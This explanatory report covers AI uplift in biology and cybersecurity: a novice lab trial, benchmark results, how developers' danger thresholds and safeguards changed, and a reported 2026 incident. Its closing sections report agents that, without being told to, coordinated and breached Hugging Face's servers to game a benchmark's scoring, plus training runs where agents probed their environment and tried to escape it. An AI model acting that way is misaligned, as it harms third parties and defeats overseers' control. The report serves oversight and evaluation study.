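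*ABC-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of biology work done with software, compared leading models with experts. According to Chan and colleagues, every model did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory work and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. This comparison leaves out the attempts that models refused.

A general model can gain specialist abilities by operating tools, without any specialised training, but it also takes on the tools' limits. A model that runs Evo 2 as released will do poorly with human viruses, because Evo 2's developers left them out of its training data. If somebody trains the tool further, every general model that can run it benefits. The most dangerous thing a general model can do in biology may therefore depend as much on which specialised tools are available as on its own training.

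### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Written tests and computer tasks don't show whether a person with a chatbot could do the physical lab work. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest laboratory trial to date of how AI assistance affects novices' performance in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

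The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) made up the core sequence of tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

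Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available in August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
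| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI access did not improve the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen before the trial. The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This interval is compatible with effects ranging from a cut in completion of about three-quarters to more than a doubling.

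The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. It did better at cell culture and succeeded about six days sooner. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time (*P* = 0.059). The gap was clearer among people who attended nearly every session (*P* = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons, and some could look significant by luck. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

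Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. The 1.4 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

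The trial was too small for the low completion rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It provides fairly good evidence against a huge effect but little evidence about a moderate one.

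Participants also didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning. So even the few who finished did not show that they could make a virus on their own.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main analysis before learning which participants had used AI, which left them less room to pick an analysis that gave a convenient result.

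### Why high test scores can go with a null result

The models seemed to help most with cell culture, but this was not the main obstacle, since over half the internet group completed it. If AI access had raised the success rate for cell culture from 55.3% to 68.8% and changed nothing else, completion of the core sequence would have risen only from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or about one more person in a group of 77.

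Cloning was harder, and the models were less reliable at it, often suggesting wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. A virologist might have spotted these errors, but beginners usually can't tell when a plausible answer is wrong.

Benchmarks don't show this problem because experts write the questions. A question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes the experiment in the right terms and includes the relevant details, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment has to notice what went wrong and describe it. The participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

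Sandbrink had distinguished several kinds of unwritten knowledge that language models might affect differently. A model could pass on small adjustments to a procedure that nobody bothers to write down, and could combine knowledge from several specialities, but it would do little for muscle memory, such as the feel of handling a pipette. The trial fits this view in one respect, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, was one of the easier tasks. Unwritten skill may be less of a barrier than many assume, at least when people can watch videos.

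The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with an expert, whereas the trial compares beginners using a model with beginners using the internet. A model can therefore outscore virologists on the test and still give little extra help to a beginner who could have found the same advice online.

### Computer-based work and later models

People gain more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which beginners worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

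The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so many of the beginners were making their results worse by overruling the model, leaving out information or asking the wrong questions. A user who gave the model the whole task might have done better. This supports the idea that the laboratory participants could have got more from their models.

Chan and colleagues cite two earlier studies of planning on paper that found little effect. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage compared with the internet. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, AI help made no significant difference to how workable participants' attack plans were. Zhang may have found a much larger effect because the models were better, but the tasks also differed, so the three studies aren't evidence of a trend.

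Robots could take over some of the physical work. For ABC-Bench, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. The AI group in the trial by Hong and colleagues also had access to o4-mini, but its final completion rate in cloning, which also involves assembling DNA, was no higher than the internet group's. The same model may be much more useful to someone with the right equipment and the training to set it up. Such people are also closer to the people described in the developers' thresholds.

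By October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. Those models have more biological knowledge, and the first GPT-Rosalind improved most over GPT-5.4 in designing materials for cloning, a task where the 2025 models gave participants inadequate help. A new trial could therefore show a larger effect. It could also show that participants with better cloning designs still get stuck at a later step, such as producing the virus.

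A repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of completion from 6.6% with a standard two-sided test. Adding a third group with a life-science model would also show whether the model's specialised training helps people do laboratory work or only raises scores on written tests.

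## How developers' danger thresholds have fared over successive releases

As AI models improved during 2026, critics began to say that developers' danger thresholds were eroding. This can mean that a model has crossed an unchanged threshold, that tests can no longer show a model is below the threshold, that the developer has rewritten the threshold, or that the developer has loosened the safeguards that go with it.

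A danger threshold weakens when its tests stop working, its wording becomes more lenient or its safeguards let more through. In each case, a dangerous model could reach the public with less protection than the developer had promised. A model crossing the threshold doesn't weaken it, because thresholds are meant to detect crossings.

### Models that crossed a fixed line

OpenAI's ratings provide the clearest record of models crossing danger thresholds because the wording of its levels stayed the same. In August 2026, OpenAI described the Critical level for cybersecurity in the same terms as in its 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also left the definition of High unchanged.

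| Date | Model | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic CB-1 | Judged likely to have crossed |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI High, both fields | Treated as High on mixed test results |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below Anthropic CB-2 | Judgement |
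| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic CB-1 | Precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Found to meet the definition |

ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

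GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday use, was the first of OpenAI's Instant models that the company treated as High in both fields. It closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons at length, on cyber tests. But OpenAI ran those tests with much more reasoning effort than customers get, and the model still did far worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on long tasks such as cyber ranges.

GPT-5.5 Instant's biology results were weaker than its High rating suggests. It beat the median expert on virology questions but scored below experts on two tests of finding faults in laboratory procedures. On a fourth test, which covered unwritten knowledge, it scored just above the experts' 80% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, and below 80% otherwise. OpenAI treats such scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a reason to rate a borderline model High.

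GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday model, received the High rating in cybersecurity three months after GPT-5.3-Codex, and in biology about ten months after ChatGPT agent. These intervals show how quickly the ratings spread to general products, but they don't show that the skills arrived without specialised training, because OpenAI says only that it trained the model on diverse datasets.

Astra is the only model in the table that its developer firmly placed above a danger threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results later gave this rating some outside support. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity seven months before it rated Astra Critical. The High rating was a precaution, so a later model may have been the first to reach that level, and the true interval between the two levels may have been shorter.

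Anthropic's judgements are harder to arrange in a sequence. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of Mythos Preview's test results, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and the model gave specific, actionable information of a kind that might save even experts substantial time. For novel weapons, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the CB-2 threshold.

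That judgement comes from a report covering models up to 15 July 2026, so it predates Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It does cover an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

### Tests that can no longer rule a model out

A developer can use a test to rule out a danger when the test measures an ability that a dangerous model would need. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses can't guide a beginner through making one, so it is probably safe in this respect. But a model may pass such a test and still lack many other abilities that a weapons project requires.

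These tests stop being useful as general models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance that a new model is above a danger threshold at 10%, and expects a model above it to pass the test 95% of the time. If models below the threshold pass only 10% of the time, a failure cuts that chance to 0.6%, low enough to rule out that the model is above the threshold. A few years later, most capable models can answer the questions, and those below the threshold pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to about 10.5%.

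On the virology test that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant, every model in the comparison beat the median expert's 22.1%, so passing that mark no longer separates one model from another. The harder troubleshooting tests still do. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the expert baseline on those, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway, so falling short was evidently not enough to rule out that classification.

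Until October 2024, Anthropic specified in advance which tests would count in deciding whether a model had reached a danger threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it then began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. This put the burden of proof on the developer, but it also made the outcome depend more on how convincing the developer found its own argument.

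By November 2025, that argument had become difficult to make. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.5* called the decision to keep that model at Anthropic's existing level of safeguards "non-trivial", and reported that the company expected to treat future models as though they had reached the next level for autonomy. On most of the autonomy tests, the model scored too close to the maximum for them to measure further progress, and Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own employees.

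The same thing happened in cybersecurity. The essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes a Claude system card in which Anthropic said it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in that field. Mythos Preview then saturated many of Anthropic's other tests. hugobowne notes that concluding catastrophic risk remained low now involved judgement calls, and that the company's new policy put less weight on ruling models in or out.

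The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations for AI research no longer register gains in capability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

Outside reviewers can check such judgements if they see the evidence behind them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 report, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, though that conclusion could still be true. Mowshowitz's later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR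 as questioning the method of a risk report but affirming that the risk was low.

A low test score is also weaker evidence of low ability if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. He agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much.

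When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, its response matters more than the saturation of the tests. OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical before it had finished testing, based on a few days of internal results and expert assessments. It announced that view the next day and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. For AI research, Anthropic judged from saturated tests and other evidence that its models were below the threshold. Either judgement could be right, but a threshold protects people much better if uncertainty leads to stronger safeguards by default, as it did for Astra and, in biology, for Opus 5.

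### The two thresholds that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two updated thresholds, one for novel chemical and biological weapons and one for automated AI research. Anthropic rewrote the weapons threshold on 26 May and changed the research threshold on 2 April and again on 8 July. The table compares the current text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February.

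| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons, help from the model | The model can "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit one |
| Novel weapons, harm | Catastrophes far beyond COVID-19 | Catastrophes comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
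| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |

The new weapons threshold requires the model to provide more help, but the weapon can be less harmful. A model that halved the time an expert team needed to make something far worse than COVID-19 could cross only the old threshold. A model that replaced a missing specialist in a project to make something about as bad as COVID-19 could cross only the new one.

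Anthropic says it made the change to more closely track the threat it was worried about, and the new text is more exact. Its example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and it puts the number of world-leading specialists in the hundreds. It compares the team's options with those in a world where the best AI models date from 2023, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's.

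However, Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors "significant uplift", which is close to the first half of the old definition, from February. A model with that rating might have crossed the old threshold, but only if the weapon could cause far more harm than COVID-19. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a judgement of Mythos 5 under the February definition. The question is more pressing because the new definition took effect about two weeks before Mythos 5 was released.

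In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model could also make a large team much faster, or help it avoid mistakes, without replacing any particular expert.

#### Automated AI research

The old research threshold compared progress with a fixed historical period. The new one requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

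This can make the line much harder to cross. Suppose, in invented units, that AI advanced by 5 units a year between 2018 and 2024, and that its fastest sustained pace without much AI help was 8 units a year. A model that made 10 units a year possible would have crossed the February line by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The July line would require 16 units a year, twice the earlier peak of 8.

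Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, their combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company could double its researchers' output and still fall far short of this, since progress also depends on chips.

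The July version also excludes a case that the April version had left open. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace does not indicate. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz considers the new text fine, though harder to parse.

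According to The Next Web, Anthropic says AI has already made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On a test of whether models could substitute for its researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. These figures show that the models were getting closer to the threshold while Anthropic was rewriting it, but not that the company changed the threshold because a model had already crossed it.

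### The end of the commitment to pause

The February rewrite, Version 3.0, removed Anthropic's unconditional commitment to stop if a model got ahead of the safeguards, a more important change than redefining a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

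Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. In its view, if careful companies pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and those that paused will lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would build agreement about risk. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

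Every developer can make this argument, which weakens it. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and the new policy drops that promise if competitors continue. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

The current version keeps two conditional promises to delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

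- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

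The wording of the research threshold therefore determines when Anthropic must consider delaying, and helps determine when an outside reviewer must examine a heavily redacted risk report. A developer could make both duties apply less often by changing only this definition. By contrast, Anthropic does not promise to pause if a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons. It plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

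Version 3.0 did add disclosure duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that this lets Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. Such a warning gives governments information they might otherwise lack.

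Anthropic still holds models back. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the pretraining of its next leading model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and said that no incident had prompted this. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A six-week delay is substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without a binding rule, but it doesn't show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

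### Changes to Fable 5's safeguards

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Its classifiers diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its own testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic said it loosened the safeguards because its classifiers were blocking harmless requests. Users could not reliably ask about laboratory results, symptoms or school biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier.

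Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology, molecular design and other work that could serve both medicine and weapons. Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company said it was committed to closing this gap through trusted access for researchers.

An 85% fall in blocked requests doesn't show whether the safeguards became weaker against dangerous requests. Suppose Fable 5 had been blocking 1,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them dangerous, and now blocks 150. Those 150 might include all 20 dangerous requests or only 3. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say how many such requests get through.

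There are good reasons to believe Anthropic's explanation. The company had said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false positives later, so the change followed a plan it had already announced. It had also blocked far more than its threshold required. Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, but diverted even ordinary questions because it had found that the model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon.

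A later change is easier to call a loosening. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, in part because users may now ask the model to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. The filter was previously supposed to block requests to find vulnerabilities, so some of these "false positives" disappeared because Anthropic changed which requests it wanted to allow, not because the classifier got better at recognising them. This is a different kind of change from letting someone ask about a blood test, though it may be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them.

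The protection can also weaken without any change to the filter. By August, Fable 5 was passing blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Fable 5, so at launch these requests must have gone to an older model. Anthropic says Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. But on the protein-design test described earlier, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. One test doesn't settle how the two compare across biology, but diverting a request is only safe if the fallback model is less capable, and later general models may close that gap. Anthropic would then need to block the requests entirely or keep an older model in service to answer them.

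A mistake may have exposed more dangerous conversations than any announced change. rud.is reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers and then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than low. This seems to be the gap behind The Next Web's headline about 133 million contractor chats. Because it was a failure to apply a safeguard, it is little evidence of whether Anthropic meant to relax its standards, but it does show that a written standard is a poor guide to the protection actually in place.

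Not every change to Fable 5 made it more permissive. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for limiting the model's help with advanced AI development without telling users when the limits applied. Anthropic kept the restriction, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but made it visible and warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

### Correction or retreat

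Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. He says he takes these policies seriously, but writes, "I no longer take such documents literally". Both predictions fit Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 fairly well, since the company rewrote the weapons threshold shortly before release and then applied stricter biology filters than the new threshold required.

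Mowshowitz argues against case-by-case judgement, saying that people under pressure to release a product will find reasons to do so. Thresholds were originally meant to settle the decision before anyone knew which model it would affect. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but he wants them to need much stronger reasons when a release is pending.

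Developers reply that they wrote many of these rules before anyone had seen the models concerned. A phrase such as "significantly help" could describe the help a search engine gives or the help a world expert gives. A company that kept every early definition would eventually spend much of its effort on threshold crossings that pose no danger, and might miss dangerous capabilities that the definitions didn't anticipate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also answered critics by pointing to costly decisions, including very aggressive biology filtering and the delay of Mythos.

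If Anthropic were only correcting vague wording, we would expect its changes to tighten the policy about as often as they loosened it. We can make a rough count from the changelog, with a judgement about each change in the last column.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to replicate and survive autonomously now prompts further tests, where it once triggered stronger safeguards | Looser |
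| 2.0, October 2024 | General requirements replace a fixed sixfold safety margin | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI research is added | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes is added | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The commitment to pause goes; regular risk reports arrive | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
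| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the novel-weapons threshold | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the AI-research threshold | Mostly looser |

Most of the looser changes concern what Anthropic must do or when. The stricter ones mostly add thresholds or let other people see and question its decisions. The insider change fits the critics' account, because it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that theft mattered little to the threats the standard addressed. That may be correct, but a company trying to avoid an expensive security project could have said the same.

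The outside check added in April has also gone unused so far. Mowshowitz reports that the trust didn't request a review of the August report, and says he would at minimum request one next time. His opinion of Anthropic still improved somewhat, because it disclosed several embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet.

A developer that rewrites a threshold could provide better evidence by judging its next few models under both the old and new versions and publishing the results. If a model crossed the old threshold, an independent reviewer's agreement that it was harmless would support the claim that the change was a correction, while a finding that it was dangerous would support the critics. The developer could also publish when it drafted the change and when it first saw the affected model's test results.

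A developer could track its filters by keeping a fixed collection of dangerous requests and reporting how many each version of a classifier misses. Anthropic already has some of the necessary data. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bug bounties, which offer outsiders money for finding ways past a safeguard. Anthropic ran these on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026, a period that includes the August change to Fable 5. If participants found successful attacks no more often after the change, with similar effort and targets, that would be good evidence that Anthropic had mainly removed false positives.

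### General models under thresholds for specialist dangers

The thresholds apply regardless of how a model gained its skills, and GPT-5.5 Instant's High rating shows that a developer can use them for an ordinary product. Testers could still miss a dangerous general model if they look for the wrong kind of ability.

General models may give a team moderate help with everything, rather than the one missing skill that the word "substitute" in Anthropic's new weapons threshold suggests. Such help compounds, as in the ten-step attack described earlier. If a model raises a team's success rate on each of ten steps from 60% to 78%, the chance of completing the project rises from about 0.6% to about 8%, although the model has not replaced an expert at any step. A test of individual expert skills would miss most of this danger. Anthropic's definition covers what a team could accomplish from beginning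 to end, so testers can use the threshold to identify such a model if they measure the whole project.

A specialised model could also escape a new risk analysis. Between regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish one for a publicly released model when that model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. If the company judges this by overall ability, a modest model trained intensively in one hazardous field might not qualify. General and specific scores can differ widely. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index but 12.5 points ahead on the test of replacing researchers, and Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills. Anthropic did include Model 2 in the August report, under a separate rule for internal models that considers risk.

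The most obvious gap, which is unrelated to how models are trained, is that Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own. While OpenAI's general models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity, Anthropic's went from almost no working browser exploits to hundreds with no formal threshold to cross. Anthropic chose to restrict the Mythos models anyway, but its policy doesn't define how capable the next general model must be before the company restricts that one too.

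## What general-purpose models have done outside tests

Developers rely mainly on tests to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and most cyber tests lack some of the defences of real systems. In July 2026, however, one of OpenAI's tests turned into an attack on a real company.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began running ExploitGym on several models in an environment that it thought was isolated. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each use software tools to work on a task. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began communicating and sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told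 to.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. They went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

The agents were trying to pass the benchmark. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

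According to OpenAI (2026), the incident implies that the abilities seen in the UK institute's tests "do apply in real-world settings". The breach answers one objection to those tests, since Hugging Face had live systems and a working security team. That team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. But the attackers had already got deep into Hugging Face's systems.

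One breach shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, whereas a benchmark usually scores each attempt separately. The breach therefore probably overstates what a single agent could do, though an attacker with enough money could also run hundreds of agents.

OpenAI was running the models without its usual filters and with a reduced tendency to refuse. It later found that the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This figure covers only models that do so unprompted, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop someone determined to misuse the model.

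Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier behaviour in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. METR also says that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

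### How OpenAI had trained the models involved

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Sol's smaller share doesn't show that it was less skilled, because the two models may have had different numbers of agents and computing budgets. Sol agents also ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data.

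Sol is a general model, and its cyber version came out a month after the breach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls Sol the company's flagship. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity, so a model below that level can still take part in a serious attack on a real company.

Neither model was a cybersecurity product, but either may have practised hacking in training. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, "among other capabilities", which could include hacking. It is unclear whether Sol's post-training included hacking exercises, but OpenAI had introduced security training five months earlier, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

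The emphasis on persistence fits the earlier gpt-oss experiment, in which the model often failed at hacking because it gave up too soon. By contrast, OpenAI found that the agents in July rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

The research model may also have had unplanned practice at hacking. In one of the training runs behind it, OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their environment, and that training reinforced this behaviour. The tasks didn't have to involve security. In May, for example, an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task during training tried to get out of its environment to find the missing files.

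A developer could therefore leave every hacking exercise out of post-training and still reward a model for hacking. Anthropic's statement that it "did not deliberately train" Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks would not rule this out. METR has suggested removing parts of the training data and comparing the results to find out what caused the agents' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The same experiment could show how much of a model's hacking skill came from such accidental practice.

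### Whether earlier tests had predicted the breach

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability should not have been a surprise. The attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, and general models had already shown they could find such flaws, build exploits and combine them. In Irregular's tests, for example, Sol found several new vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software. On ExploitBench, a Mythos model once produced a browser exploit more reliable than the best earlier human attempts.

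The UK institute had seen a small version of the same behaviour when it accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge. The model tried to reach the testing infrastructure directly and set off a security alert.

Someone who looked at the latest test results would have expected an attack like this to be possible. The tests came from several organisations, most of the results predated the breach, and the models were tested with safeguards switched off, which is how OpenAI was running them. The Mythos models and Sol scored far above the earlier trend, so extrapolating from 2025 might have led someone to expect such an attack later. The right warning signs are easy to pick out after an event, and Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

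### Attacks by people using Claude

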